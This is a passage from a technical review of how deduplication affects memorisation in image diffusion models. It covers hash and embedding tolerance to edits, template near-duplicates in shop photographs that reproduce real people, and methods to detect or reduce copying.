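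Webster's counts are also approximate. The labelling missed some obvious copies because of a slightly different crop or a small distortion, but the published list of copies also contains repeats. *From Modes to Memories* had to remove many of these repeats by hand before using the list, especially among the template copies, where one layout could appear several times with different patterns.

In *Understanding and Mitigating Copying in Diffusion Models*, Somepalli, Singla and colleagues (2023) compared Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.1 without selecting captions known to make the older model copy images. They took eight million neighbouring entries from LAION-2B's list, where images from similar websites are close together, and compared every pair using SSCD. Linking pairs with a similarity above 0.7 gave about 50 groups of at least 250 images, around 45,000 images in total. They gave each model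 40 captions from every group and checked whether the output matched the group's images.

The older model closely copied the pictures in some groups, but only in groups with similar captions. The newer model copied almost none. This agrees with Webster's result, although according to the figure's description, some copies remained in groups with very similar captions. The comparison also covers only fifty groups, all so heavily duplicated that even a basic search for duplicates should find them. It gives little information about a portrait with ten or twenty altered copies.

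### How much of the change is due to deduplication?

Stable Diffusion 2 differs from its predecessor in more than the number of duplicates in its training data. Its developers also selected the data differently and replaced OpenAI's CLIP text encoder, the network that turns the prompt into numbers, with one called OpenCLIP. A caption that singles out a photograph with one encoder may not do so with another. In separate experiments, Somepalli and colleagues found that models copied more when the text encoder was trained along with the rest of the model, so the encoder can affect copying even when the training images stay the same. If the new selection of data also left out some of the photographs that the older model had copied, the newer model could not have copied them, with or without deduplication.

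Most of what outsiders know about the deduplication comes from the model's developers. According to Webster, they used a perceptual hash. Somepalli and colleagues rely on a 2022 statement by Emad Mostaque, then head of Stability AI, which developed the model, and describe the data as "at least partially" deduplicated. Without knowing what share of images was removed or what similarity threshold was used, no one can connect the fall in copying to a particular strength of deduplication.

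Later papers sometimes repeat the result without these qualifications. For example, *You Don't Need All That Attention* cites Webster for the claim that verbatim copying is much rarer in newer models trained on deduplicated data. It tests Stable Diffusion 2 only on template copies, which is reasonable for its experiment but adds no independent evidence for the claim.

Still, the other changes probably do not explain the whole fall. OpenAI's test and the one in the Stable Diffusion 3 paper both showed a large reduction, and neither depends on the switch between these two versions. For heavily duplicated pictures in a web-scale training set, deduplication probably reduces copying at least severalfold. The fivefold reduction is a better rough guide than OpenAI's result of zero because it comes from a search with 500 attempts per caption. Neither figure applies to photographs that were already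 rare in the data before deduplication.

Somepalli and colleagues also tested how often Stable Diffusion 2.1 copies in ordinary use. They generated pictures from 100,000 user-written prompts and compared them with about 400 million images, roughly 40% of the training set. About 1.2% of the pictures had an SSCD similarity above 0.5 to a training image. One of the matches involved a picture captioned "Jake Gyllenhaal", the name of an American actor.

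This 1.2% rate is far higher than the one in 3,300 captions that produced copies when Carlini and colleagues tested the older model, but the two figures measure different things. Carlini and colleagues counted only almost identical pictures, whereas a similarity of 0.5 can also mean that a model has copied just an object or part of the scene. Some of the 1,200 matches were also false alarms caused by plain textures. Somepalli and colleagues left 60% of the training set out of their search, so they may have missed other copies. Their result indicates how much copying may remain after deduplication, but they did not run the same prompts through version 1.4, so it can't show how much copying deduplication prevented.

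Papers on newer models do not always report a test of whether deduplication reduces copying. *HiDream-O1-Image* gives a lower risk of memorisation as one reason for deduplication, but its description of the procedure does not include a count of copies before and after.

### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, usually on a small set of pictures. Because it takes much less computation than training from scratch, researchers can repeat it with and without duplicates while keeping the other settings the same. Somepalli and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on 10,000 images from LAION and on Imagenette, a set of photographs in ten categories. They varied how much more often the duplicated pictures appeared in training than the others, and generated 4,000 images from each resulting model. They measured copying by the similarity score that only 5% of the generated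 images exceeded, because an average would hide a few copies.

More duplication generally led to more copying, but on the LAION images, the similarity rose only until training used the duplicated pictures ten times as often as the others, and then fell. Even without any duplication, the model fine-tuned on these images produced pictures closer to the training set than the training images were to one another. The original Stable Diffusion 2.1 scored much lower for similarity, so the model had acquired this similarity during fine-tuning. In a training set of 10,000 images, removing all duplicates was not enough to prevent copying.

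*Filtering Memorization from Parameter-Space in Diffusion Models* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct figures from a controlled comparison. It studied LoRAs, small sets of additional weights that people train on their own pictures and add to an existing model. Users share hundreds of thousands of LoRAs online, often to produce a particular style or character. The researchers trained LoRAs for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the larger SDXL on three kinds of pictures: celebrity portraits from CelebA-HQ, drawings of Pokémon, and art from LAION. They added 50 copies of each of 50 pictures to every training set, then repeated the training after removing near-duplicates.

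They measured the average SSCD similarity between each generated image and the repeated picture that belonged to its prompt:

| Training pictures | Model | With duplicates | After deduplication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrity portraits | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.93 | 0.53 |
| Celebrity portraits | SDXL | 0.84 | 0.56 |
| Pokémon | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| Pokémon | SDXL | 0.74 | 0.63 |
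| LAION art | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| LAION art | SDXL | 0.79 | 0.73 |

Deduplication lowered the average similarity in all six cases, with little change in how well the pictures matched their prompts. However, the duplication was extreme. The Pokémon set has only about 800 images, so the 2,500 added files made up three quarters of the training data. The averages also don't show how many generated images were close copies. After deduplication, all six were still above 0.5, the level that Somepalli and colleagues treat as a sign of possible copying. One likely reason is that deduplication keeps one file of each picture, and fine-tuning on a small set uses that file many times.

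The reduction was largest for the portraits, from 0.93 to 0.53 with Stable Diffusion 1.5. SSCD compares whole pictures, so the output resembled the particular training photograph much less. This doesn't show whether the person in the output was still recognisable. The experiment also shows that anyone who later fine-tunes a base model on repeated portraits can make it copy them, however carefully its original developer removed duplicates from the training data.

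## Which altered copies of a photograph does the search miss?

Whether a search finds an altered copy of a photograph depends on what the edit changes and what the search's hash or embedding measures. Suppose an actor's agency publishes a half-length press portrait with a pale studio backdrop. One newspaper saves it at a lower quality and another shrinks it. A fan site crops it to the face, a blog mirrors it, and other sites add a caption, a border or a sepia filter. Others paste it into a collage of a film's cast or replace the backdrop with a beach.

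### What a perceptual hash tolerates

McKeown and Buchanan (2022), in *Hamming Distributions of Popular Perceptual Hashing Techniques*, made altered copies of 250,000 photographs from Flickr and counted how many bits of each hash changed. The hashes included pHash, which has 64 bits, and PDQ, Facebook's 256-bit version of the same idea. For comparison, they also measured about 50 million random pairs of different photographs. Converted from fractions to bits, the average distances were:

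| Change to the photograph | pHash (of 64 bits) | PDQ (of 256 bits) | Copies with an unchanged pHash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged to 150% | 0.1 | 6 | 94% |
| Saved at 30% JPEG quality | 0.3 | 2 | 84% |
| Reduced to a 96-pixel thumbnail | 1.6 | 18 | 39% |
| Small watermark in a corner | 7.9 | 26 | 4.5% |
| 5% cropped from each side | 10.8 | 83 | 0.04% |
| Black border added | 17.0 | 101 | 0% |
| Mirrored | 31.4 | 127 | 0% |
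| *A different photograph* | 31.4 | 128 | 0% |

The newspapers' copies are easy to find. pHash shrinks the picture and then discards the fine detail that compression damages, so a search that allows two differing bits would match nearly all of these copies. It would miss a rare few, and the worst recompressed copy differed from its original in 30 bits.

Cropping 5% from each side leaves 81% of the picture but changes about 11 bits. The remaining part is stretched to fill the original area, so the eyes, the shoulders and the edge of the backdrop move relative to the fixed wave patterns. A dark border squeezes the picture towards the middle and adds a coarse pattern of its own. It also makes unrelated pictures look more alike. Two different photographs with the same border differed in about 27 bits on average, compared with 31 without it.

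The search misses a mirrored portrait because its hash is about as far from the original's as the hash of an unrelated picture. Flipping a picture from left to right multiplies each coefficient C(u,v) by (−1)ᵛ, so the 32 coefficients with odd v change sign. The median of all 64 coefficients is usually close to zero, so a change of sign usually changes the bit. The distance between the two hashes is therefore about 32, the same as for two hashes that agree only by chance. A developer can catch mirrored copies by also hashing a mirrored version of every picture.

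The effect of a colour filter depends on how it changes the shades of grey. If it turns every grey value p into a·p + b, with a above zero, it multiplies the median and every coefficient except C(0,0) by a, so the bits stay the same. A filter that darkens blues and lightens reds can change which parts of the picture are light and dark. Aubin and colleagues show copies with slightly different colour grading whose hashes differ by four bits, but they also list colour shifts among the edits that pHash handles badly. A new backdrop changes much of the pattern of light and dark, and in a collage the portrait contributes only a small part of that pattern.

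Dalins, Wilson and Boudry (2019), in *PDQ & TMK + PDQF*, tested PDQ on 225,887 images from Australian police investigations, using the cut-off of 30 differing bits that PDQ's developers recommend. PDQ matched 99.96% of copies saved in another format, but it missed just over half of those with an opaque logo a quarter the size of the picture's shorter side. Cropping away less than 5% of a picture was enough to put copies past the cut-off, and at around 20%, copies differed from the originals by about as many bits as unrelated pictures do.

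A cut-off of 30 bits should produce very few false matches, because McKeown and Buchanan's random pairs differed in 128 bits on average. At least one of their 50 million pairs would have matched because it differed in only 10 bits, but it may have been a real near-duplicate. For pHash, the closest random pair differed in 6 bits, so a cut-off of 2 bits would have produced no false matches in that sample.

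### What an embedding tolerates

SSCD tolerates more edits because its developers trained it on them. Pizzi, Roy and colleagues describe the training in *A Self-Supervised Descriptor for Image Copy Detection* (2022). The program makes two altered versions of each image and adjusts the network so that the embeddings of those two versions move closer together, while those of different images move apart. The edits include mirroring, cropping, blurring, rotation, colour changes, JPEG compression, and added text or emoji. In a few cases, the program also blends two images or pastes part of one into another.

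The recompressed, resized, mirrored, filtered and captioned portraits should therefore stay close to the original. A thin border is not on the list, but it leaves most of the picture intact. Aubin and colleagues also show pairs with a replaced background that SSCD matched after pHash had missed them. The tight face crop and the collage are harder, because SSCD computes one embedding for the whole file. Pizzi and colleagues acknowledge that it has difficulty with composite images in which the copied part covers only a small area.

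CLIP's embeddings depend on what a caption would describe. Mirroring, resizing or recompressing a portrait wouldn't change its caption, so these edits should hardly change the embedding, and the same is probably true of a mild filter or a thin border. Adding a beach background, putting the portrait in a collage with other actors or printing words across it might change the caption, so these edits could change the embedding more. The embedding of a face crop might be close to those of other close-ups of the actor, which would make it hard to find a threshold that separates copies from different photographs. These are predictions based on how OpenAI trained CLIP, not measured detection rates for each edit.

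The main test of SSCD uses DISC21, a benchmark that Douze, Tolias and colleagues introduced in *The 2021 Image Similarity Dataset and Challenge* (2021). Pizzi and colleagues used a version with a million reference images and 50,000 query images, 10,000 of which are altered copies of a reference image. SSCD ranked the correct original first for 78% of these copies. SimCLR, the general-purpose image network that SSCD builds on, did so for 39%.

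The 78% counts a copy as found if no other reference image is closer, even when the similarity is low. Deduplication needs a fixed threshold, so the 78% is not the share of copies that a deduplication program would delete. At the recommended threshold of 0.75, about 90% of the matches on DISC21 are correct, but that figure doesn't measure how many real copies score below 0.75. However, Douze and colleagues made the edits harder than those usually found online, so ordinary web copies should be easier to find.

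More than 200 participants competed on DISC21, and *Results and findings of the 2021 Image Similarity Challenge* (Papakipos, Tolias and colleagues, 2022) compares the results by type of edit. Severe crops and pictures pasted into unrelated images were the hardest. One of the strongest entries found the original in about half of the cases where only 6% to 12% of its area remained. When the original covered less than a fifth of another picture, the same entry found it about 80% of the time. These rates also come from rankings without a fixed threshold.

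A face may take up about a tenth of a half-length portrait, so a tight crop would fall within the range where that entry found only half. The entry was also allowed to use any method, including direct comparison of two pictures, so a search with one embedding per picture would probably find fewer. Papakipos and colleagues found that each extra edit reduced performance more than the one before, so a face crop with a filter and a caption is probably even harder to find.

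Aubin and colleagues checked the 0.75 threshold on real web pictures, but only on pairs that SSCD had already selected as neighbours. They could therefore find false matches but not missed copies, such as a face crop that SSCD placed far from the original.

### Why finding 97% of pairs does not mean removing 97% of copies

OpenAI reported finding 97% of duplicate pairs in its test, and the misses it described were pairs split between clusters. The figure therefore probably doesn't account for edited copies that its network failed to recognise. Even if it did, the number of copies left in the data would depend on which pairs the search missed.

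Suppose that a group contains 200 copies of a photograph and the search has a 97% chance of finding each pair, independently of the others. A copy has no match only if the search misses all 199 of its pairs, which has a probability of 0.03¹⁹⁹, or about 1 in 10³⁰³. The program would almost certainly join all 200 files into one group, keep one and delete 199. Even if the search found only 3% of pairs, the expected number of files without a match would be 200 × 0.97¹⁹⁹, or about 0.5.

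Real misses are unlikely to be independent, because a search that fails on one tight face crop will probably fail on the next. Suppose 20 of the 200 files are face crops, and the search matches none of them to the 180 fuller versions or to one another because their framing and filters differ. It misses 3,790 pairs, of which 3,600 (20 × 180) are between the crops and the fuller versions and 190 are among the crops. The search still finds 81% of all pairs, but removing the duplicates it finds leaves 21 files, one fuller version and all 20 crops. If the crops matched one another, only two files would remain.

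A high average for the whole collection can hide such a group, because the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of a group's size. Suppose a collection has 100 portraits like this one and an icon that appears 10,000 times. The icon accounts for about 50 million pairs and the portraits for about two million. If the search finds every pair of icon copies, it misses only 379,000 of the 52 million pairs. Its recall is over 99%, but all 20 face crops of every portrait remain in the collection.

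An intermediate version, such as a head-and-shoulders crop, might match both the full portrait and the tight crop. Union-find would then put all three in one group. Popular photographs are more likely to have such versions online. Where none exists, the model trains on 20 crops of one photograph. If the model then reproduces the cropped face almost unchanged, that is still photo reproduction, even though the program deleted nearly all the fuller copies.

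### Copies, other frames and other photographs

Pizzi and colleagues count two images as copies only if they come from the same original picture. The tight face crop meets that definition, so a detector that leaves it in the data has missed a copy. Another frame from the same photo session does not, even if the actor has only lowered his chin slightly and most readers would confuse the two. Neither does a street photograph of him taken ten years later, which shares only the person with the portrait. A copy detector should leave both of these photographs in the data, and matching either to the portrait would be a false match.

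Detectors make such false matches. Pizzi and colleagues warn that SSCD may treat different photographs of one scene as copies. In the DISC21 competition, false matches often showed the same face from a slightly different viewpoint, and all the leading entries scored lower on faces than on other pictures. The DISC21 benchmark may exaggerate this problem because its face images are frames from videos of paid actors, and many of those frames look alike.

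A developer may still want to remove some frames from a photo session. Like OpenAI's clock drawings, twenty almost identical frames could make a model memorise one appearance, here the actor's pose and clothes. A developer who removes them is choosing to remove distinct photographs as well as copies.

The later street photograph matters mainly for identity reproduction, and even a perfect copy detector would leave it in the data. Before making the copies for DISC21, Douze and colleagues altered about half of the face images with face-swapping software to make it harder for a program to match a copy to its original by comparing the faces.

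### Would a looser threshold catch more?

Developers could find more of the altered copies by accepting weaker matches, but they would also match more unrelated pictures. The makers of one pHash library suggest a cut-off of 22 bits, which would include most of McKeown and Buchanan's lightly cropped and bordered copies. But the unrelated pictures in that study differed by 31.4 bits on average, with a standard deviation of about 4. If those distances follow a bell curve, roughly 1% to 2% of unrelated pairs would also match. In a collection of two billion images, each picture would match at least 20 million others, so the cut-off would be useless for automatic deletion.

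PDQ's software can also compute extra hashes for rotated and mirrored copies of a picture. In tests by Dalins and colleagues that used these, the closest hash of a cropped copy averaged about 57 bits from the original's. The cut-off would have to rise from 30 to nearly 60 to catch many of the crops, which they expected to produce more false matches and slower searches.

Lowering the SSCD threshold removes distinct photographs of related scenes as well as unrelated ones. Below 0.75, Aubin and colleagues found different frames from the same series, which they chose to keep for variety. Their own threshold may already have removed some distinct images. If one in ten of the 5.22 million images deleted at this stage was a false match, as the result on DISC21 would suggest, they lost about 520,000 distinct images. This estimate is rough because DISC21 contains different pictures and its 90% is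 the share of matched pairs that were correct, not of deleted files.

Douze and colleagues point out that false matches increase much faster than missed copies when a system moves from a small test to a large platform. Operators of large systems therefore tend to act only on confident matches and accept that they will miss many copies.

Developers can also collect weak matches and have a second program compare each pair in detail before deleting anything, for example by checking whether small regions of one picture appear in the other. This should work better for collages and tight crops than comparing a single embedding of each whole picture, and Pizzi and colleagues recommend such methods for copies that fill only part of a picture. But it takes a lot of computation. If a developer retrieved 64 neighbours for every picture, as Aubin and colleagues did, a collection of two billion pictures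 would produce up to 128 billion pairs to check.

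## Why do pictures made from a shared template survive, and whose faces do they contain?

A shop that sells T-shirts with 3,000 different prints can photograph a model once in a plain shirt and have software add each print. The resulting images are template near-duplicates, meaning they are identical except in one region. A duplicate search that compares whole images may treat them as different pictures because the prints differ. But the model's face, hair and pose are the same in every file, so a generator trained on all of them is in effect trained on that one photograph thousands of times.

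### How one photograph becomes thousands of files

Print-on-demand shops make an item only after someone orders it, so offering another design costs them almost nothing. Yarkoni, Sharif and Livni (2026), in *Reconstructing Template-Memorized Images from Natural Prompts*, describe how software makes the product pictures by masking the area of a photograph where the design belongs and blending the artwork into it. The software can also show a design on different products, from different angles and in different lighting. Many websites may use pictures from a single platform.

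LAION's makers collected its images from the open web, so it probably contains many of these pictures. Yarkoni and colleagues found support for this in the list of duplicates that Webster and colleagues published for LAION-2B. They also found many other variants of the same photographs that the list did not mark as duplicates.

A print across the chest can change a perceptual hash a good deal, since even a small corner watermark put most copies past a strict cut-off in McKeown and Buchanan's tests. An embedding can also depend heavily on the print, which is often the most distinctive part of the picture. But some designs on a shared template scored above Aubin and colleagues' SSCD threshold, so a search like theirs would remove some variants and leave others.

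The files that stay still add up in training. The network predicts the noise at every point of a picture, and the squared error is a sum over those points. For a picture xᵢ with a print, the loss therefore has two parts:

ℓ(xᵢ) = ℓ_shared(xᵢ) + ℓ_print(xᵢ)

If M of the N files in the training set use the same photograph, the first part is nearly the same in all of them. Together they contribute

(M/N) · ℓ_shared + (1/N) · [ℓ_print(x₁) + … + ℓ_print(x_M)]

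The shared region has about the same weight as if the training set held M identical copies of the photograph, while each print has the weight of only one file. This is approximate because the network uses the whole picture to predict the noise at each point. The difference in weight suggests that a model should copy the person and the background but vary the print.

The person in such a picture may not be a paid model. *Make 45 Becomes 46 Again Shirt*, an article from the American fact-checking site Snopes, traces an image used to sell T-shirts to a photograph of a man at a political rally in Washington in September 2017. Someone had replaced the slogan on his shirt. According to Snopes' *Media Literacy* (2022), such edited shirts are very common online. Neither article shows that a generator was trained on these pictures, but anyone whose photograph circulates with many slogans could end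 up in a training set, just as a shop's model could.

### Comparing only the part that stays the same

To recognise copies of templates in a model's output, Webster used a distance that leaves out the changing region:

d = min over j and k of ‖ m ⊙ (yⱼₖ − gⱼ) ‖²

Here gⱼ is the picture generated with random seed j, and yⱼₖ is its k-th nearest neighbour in LAION-2B, measured with CLIP. The mask m is 0 for pixels in the changing region and 1 for all others, so multiplying by it pixel by pixel (⊙) sets any difference inside that region to zero. The result is the smallest distance over all the seeds and neighbours.

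Suppose a print covers 20% of a photograph. The generated picture differs from the training image by 0.02 outside the print, about as much as JPEG compression would cause, and by 0.5 inside it. The root-mean-square difference over the whole picture is √(0.8 × 0.02² + 0.2 × 0.5²), or about 0.22. Carlini and colleagues used a limit of 0.15, so their test would not count the picture as a copy. If the print is masked, the difference over the remaining pixels is 0.02.

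Webster then compared how often the training images behind exact copies and template copies recurred in LAION-2B. Without the mask, the template images had relatively few duplicates, which helps explain why more template copies than exact copies remained in models trained on deduplicated data. Webster noticed that many images with few ordinary duplicates had very many variants that differed in one region. However, Webster gave no duplicate counts with the mask applied, so the explanation is plausible but not directly measured.

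The search probably also missed many templates. It started from the two million images with the most whole-image duplicates, which would leave out a photograph that appears only in versions with different prints. Webster also chose pictures that were very close to a training image before masking, and avoided those on a plain white background, which is common in shop photographs.

A copied region does not always come from a template. In *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?* (2022), Stable Diffusion 1.4 generated images from 9,000 LAION captions. About 170 of the images had an SSCD similarity above 0.5 to a training image, often because the model had reused only an object or a background. The matching training images had 34 duplicates on average, compared with about 12 for a random image from the same part of LAION. These duplicate counts included only images with a similarity above 0.95, so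 they mostly reflect ordinary duplicates.

In the same study, when a prompt included a stock phrase for printed wall art, about 20% of the generated images contained one particular sofa from shop pictures in LAION, whatever artwork the rest of the prompt described.

### Product models in generated pictures

Yarkoni and colleagues studied this effect systematically, without using the training data. They tested 108 short product phrases, like the category names in online shops, together with general descriptions such as a colour or a floral pattern. Stable Diffusion 1.4 generated 11,400 images. The researchers looked for surroundings that recurred around different designs, and traced many of them to photographs on shop websites.

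Of the 108 phrases, 43 yielded at least one template, and the researchers identified 67 templates in all. Most of the phrases that worked were for household goods, phone cases and similar items, but some were for clothing. The number of templates rose steadily as the researchers tried more phrases, without levelling off, so they would probably have found more with a longer list.

This total is hard to compare with the number of copies in the extraction experiment, which counted only whole photographs. Yarkoni and colleagues counted templates, each of which can carry any number of designs, and relied partly on their own visual judgement. They also chose phrases they expected to work.

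Some of the templates contained real people. Yarkoni and colleagues show three generated images of people next to the shop photographs they matched to the same people. They name one of the three, citing a magazine article. The prompts named no one and mentioned only a type of clothing and a pattern. Yarkoni and colleagues do not say how many templates contain a recognisable face.

These results count as photo reproduction because the person appears in the pose and framing of a particular photograph. Where the face is clear enough to recognise, they also count as identity reproduction. Stable Diffusion 1.4 often deforms faces, and some product photographs show only the torso, but Yarkoni and colleagues point out that a tattoo, haircut or pose may still identify someone. They did not compare the faces with a face-recognition program or test whether the model could show the same people in new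 poses.

The portrait of Ann Graham Lotz appeared when someone typed her name, so the user knew whom the picture was meant to show. But a user who asks for a picture of a T-shirt may assume the generator invented the person wearing it. The people in the photographs had agreed to pose for a shop and may not have expected a generator to reuse their faces.

### Did other people see the copying?

Because so much of the labelling was by eye, Yarkoni and colleagues checked it using 56 source images and 70 volunteers recruited through personal networks. Each question showed a participant a source image and two generated images, and asked which generated image seemed to contain elements copied from the source. Participants could also answer "both" or "none". The second generated image normally came from the same prompt as the first but with a different seed, so it showed the same kind of product.

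Each participant answered 18 or 19 questions, about a third of the set, which would give each source image roughly 23 answers. Participants generally agreed with the researchers' labels, including for pictures that copied only some elements. This supports the claim that non-experts can see the copying. However, participants judged whether a picture contained copied elements, not whether they could recognise a person.

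### How often would an ordinary user get such a picture?

Yarkoni and colleagues searched two public collections of real prompts for their product phrases. They found 12,706 matches among 7.13 million Midjourney prompts (about one in 560) and 818 among 1.8 million Stable Diffusion prompts (about one in 2,200).

The researchers then selected 35 of these prompts, 20 from Midjourney and 15 from Stable Diffusion, and generated new images from them. Fifteen of the 35 reproduced a template, eight from Midjourney and seven from Stable Diffusion. This share does not estimate how often prompts in general reproduce templates, because the researchers chose the shortest prompts, which have the fewest other words to steer the model away from a template. They also appear to have run all 35 on Stable Diffusion 1.4, so the results for the Midjourney prompts do not show what Midjourney gave its users, and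 the original images were no longer available.

Even if every prompt with one of these phrases reproduced a template, that would be less than 0.2% of the prompts in either collection. Other phrases may also reproduce templates, so the total could be higher. The experiment does show that people type such prompts without trying to extract anything.

### Later models and blended people

DeepFloyd's developers deduplicated its training data, but Yarkoni and colleagues still found templates in its output, including some they had not found in Stable Diffusion 1.4. They found others in Midjourney v4, whose training data is not public.

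They also tried the phrases that had worked on Stable Diffusion 1.4 on three later models: Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, FLUX Schnell from Black Forest Labs, and Midjourney 6.1. All three reproduced some templates, but less than the older models, and the copies were often partial:

- Stable Diffusion 3.5 was more resistant. For one beach towel, it no longer reproduced the original photograph, but its images still contained recognisable elements, such as a person in a particular pose. That prompt included the full product description from a shop.
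- Midjourney 6.1 usually changed details of the picture. A T-shirt prompt that had given nearly exact copies in an earlier version still produced images that closely resembled the source.
- For FLUX Schnell, Yarkoni and colleagues show examples of copied templates but do not describe them in detail.

No rates are reported for these models. The phrases came from tests on an older model, so a search designed for each newer one might find more.

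Yarkoni and colleagues found generated people who combine features from two and sometimes three photographs. In one picture, the tattoo came from one real photograph and the hair from another. Such a picture reproduces parts of photographs but may not be a recognisable likeness of anyone.

Blends are difficult to detect by comparing whole images, for a reason that *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?* sets out. If a generated picture G takes elements from two photographs A and B, the triangle inequality requires that

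d(A,B) ≤ d(G,A) + d(G,B)

If A and B are unrelated and lie a distance of 1 apart, G must be at least 0.5 from one of them, so it can't be very close to both when distance is measured over the whole image. The study avoids this by splitting each embedding into chunks for different parts of the picture and using the similarity of the best-matching chunk.

A template's background can also appear with the wrong product. Yarkoni and colleagues found that a tank-top prompt produced the background of a known T-shirt template. Shops reuse photographs across products, so the training data may have contained that combination. To rule this out, they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on coffee-mug pictures they had made from a few templates. When prompted for a tea cup, the model repeated or blended the mug backgrounds, although its training data had never paired them with a tea cup.

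In the same experiment, crudely pasted designs led to exact copies of the templates, while realistic ones led only to blends and altered copies. This is direct evidence that training on a repeated background with a repeated phrase can cause the copying. But fine-tuning on a few templates is much more concentrated than training on LAION-2B, so the experiment doesn't indicate how many variants it takes for a large model to copy a template.

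### Scoring the person and the background separately

*Exploring Local Memorization in Diffusion Models via Bright Ending Attention* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes an attempt to measure this partial copying automatically, using a mask obtained from the generator itself. As Stable Diffusion removes noise, it gives each word of the prompt a weight at each place in the picture. In the last step, a marker at the end of the prompt normally has almost no weight, but in memorised regions its weight is unusually high. A map of these weights therefore serves as the mask, showing where the model is copying.

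Chen and colleagues scored several measures by F1, which falls with missed copies and false alarms and equals 1 when there are none. SSCD alone scored 1.000 on complete copies and 0.940 on partial ones. Most of the improvement on partial copies came from adding an ordinary pixel distance, which raised the score to 0.991. Applying the mask as well raised it to 0.995.

A detector based on this method did much worse when Yarkoni and colleagues tried it on their own templates. It found 72% of the copies, but only 52% of the images it flagged were copies. A related technique that rewrites risky prompts reduced the number of phrases that produced a template from 28 to 22. This technique assumes that copying depends on one specific prompt, but many different prompts can lead to the same template.

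*Demystifying Foreground-Background Memorization in Diffusion Models* (Di, Lu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a measure called FB-Mem. A segmentation program first separates the main subject of each picture, the foreground, from the background. FB-Mem then compares the whole generated picture with a training image, then the foregrounds, then the backgrounds. It labels the picture a complete, foreground or background copy according to which comparison first scores above a set threshold, or not memorised if none does.

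The comparison uses MS-SSIM, a standard measure of how well two pictures agree in brightness, contrast and structure at several sizes. Di and colleagues chose it after testing it against SSCD on 1,500 generated images that they had labelled by hand:

| Task | Accuracy, SSCD | Accuracy, MS-SSIM | Correct ranking, SSCD | Correct ranking, MS-SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete copy or new picture? | 99.5% | 99.7% | 100% | 99.4% |
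| Template copy or new picture? | 66.1% | 65.1% | 99.2% | 96.2% |
| Complete copy or template copy? | 83.1% | 91.3% | 87.5% | 88.4% |

Accuracy depends on fixed cut-offs, which for template copies were 0.5 for SSCD and 0.6 for MS-SSIM. The ranking columns give the chance that a random example of the first kind scores higher than one of the second. SSCD ranked template copies above new pictures 99.2% of the time, but at its usual cut-off it classified only about two thirds of the images correctly. So the embedding contained information about the copied region, and a different cut-off would have worked much better on these images. That cut-off might produce too many false matches in a web-sized collection, which has far more unrelated pairs.

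Di and colleagues then used FB-Mem to test methods that alter a trained model to reduce copying. Most of these methods removed over 90% of complete copies and much of the background copying, but foreground copies remained. When they generated 20 images per prompt, a single prompt produced matches with up to 17 different training images, so blocking the link between a prompt and one picture would leave its links to the others. Stable Diffusion 3 copied little when given the same prompts, though Di and colleagues acknowledge that it may have memorised pictures for different ones.

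FB-Mem treats copied backgrounds as less harmful, which makes sense for a common pattern or a plain wall. But in a T-shirt template, the foreground probably includes the model's face and the changing print, so a very different print could lower the foreground score even if the face were identical. A measure for product models would need to separate the face from the clothes. FB-Mem also measures only whether a photo is reproduced, so it would miss the same person in a different photo.

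### Could a search remove templates from the training data?

The simplest approach is to loosen the threshold for matching whole images. Webster suggests the kind of matching used in SemDeDup, which groups images with similar content. OpenAI's experience somewhat supports this, because its search matched template near-duplicates such as the clock drawings, and its model then stopped copying them. But that result is weak evidence about photographs of people.

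A looser threshold also deletes pictures that share no template. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) describes using SemDeDup's method to reduce 377 million LAION images to 199 million with negligible loss of performance. That result is for CLIP, and an image generator's performance might drop more, because it has to learn details that CLIP can ignore, such as how different prints look on fabric.

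Masked comparison would be more precise, but the developer does not know where the mask should go. The program could find the matching pixels in each pair, but it would then have to compare the images themselves and not just their embeddings. In the test by Di and colleagues, MS-SSIM took 24 seconds to compare one image with 500 others. At that speed, one GPU would need nearly 200 years to check 64 neighbours for each of two billion images. The search would also miss any variant whose print put it outside the nearest 64.

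Hashing parts of each image should take much less computation. A program could cut every picture into 16 tiles and store a 64-bit perceptual hash for each tile. LAION-2B's 2.32 billion images would produce about 37 billion hashes, which would take up roughly 300 gigabytes. The most compact whole-image index takes up only ten gigabytes, but a large server could still handle the tile hashes. Variants of one shop photograph normally line up exactly, so the tiles away from the print should have equal or nearly equal hashes. The program could then group files that share enough tiles.

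Such a search would make errors too. Plain white tiles match across millions of unrelated product pictures, so the program would have to ignore them. A crop or a wider margin shifts the content of every tile, so the program may miss the match. The search would also have to cover the whole collection, whereas the tile comparison in the extraction experiment checked small batches of generated images, and it is uncertain how many false matches the larger search would produce.

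A program that looks only for repeated surroundings could also remove pictures that a developer wants to keep. If a school photographer took portraits of 500 pupils in front of the same backdrop, the program could treat them as one template and delete the portraits of 499 pupils. Requiring the tiles that contain the face to match would prevent this, but it would not remove templates that contain no people, such as a furnished room with interchangeable carpets.

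Even when the match is correct, keeping only one file from a T-shirt template removes thousands of real designs, many with lettering that a generator could learn from. A developer could instead keep, say, 20 files per template, which would reduce the weight of the shared region from M/N to 20/N and preserve some variety. The developer could also keep every file but exclude the shared region from the loss in all but a few of them, so that the model still learns from the prints.

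*Mitigating Memorization in Text-to-Image Diffusion via Region-Aware Prompt Augmentation* (2026) proposes changing the captions but not the pictures. A detector finds objects in each training image, and a program writes alternative captions that mention the objects and their positions. Training then varies the caption used for each image, favoring those that best match the picture according to CLIP. This could weaken the connection between a short product phrase and a particular photograph, but it would not reduce the number of files that contain the photographed model's face.

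Removing template duplicates could greatly reduce how often the training data shows someone who appears online mainly as a shop model. Suppose a woman posed for five photographs and the shop added 2,000 designs to each. A whole-image search for duplicates might leave most of the 10,000 files, while keeping one file per template would leave five. The weight of each photograph and the combined weight of all her pictures would then fall by a factor of 2,000.

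## Can a model memorise a photograph it saw only once?

Even removing every duplicate leaves one copy of each photograph, usually with its original caption, and a model can memorise a photograph from that one copy. Small models readily memorise unduplicated pictures when each has its own label. Carlini and colleagues extracted three unduplicated pictures from Google's Imagen, though none from Stable Diffusion.

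A photograph that appears only once in a collection is still used more than once if training passes through the whole collection repeatedly. One project may use it three times and another 12,000 times. Much of the disagreement about captions and copies comes from this difference.

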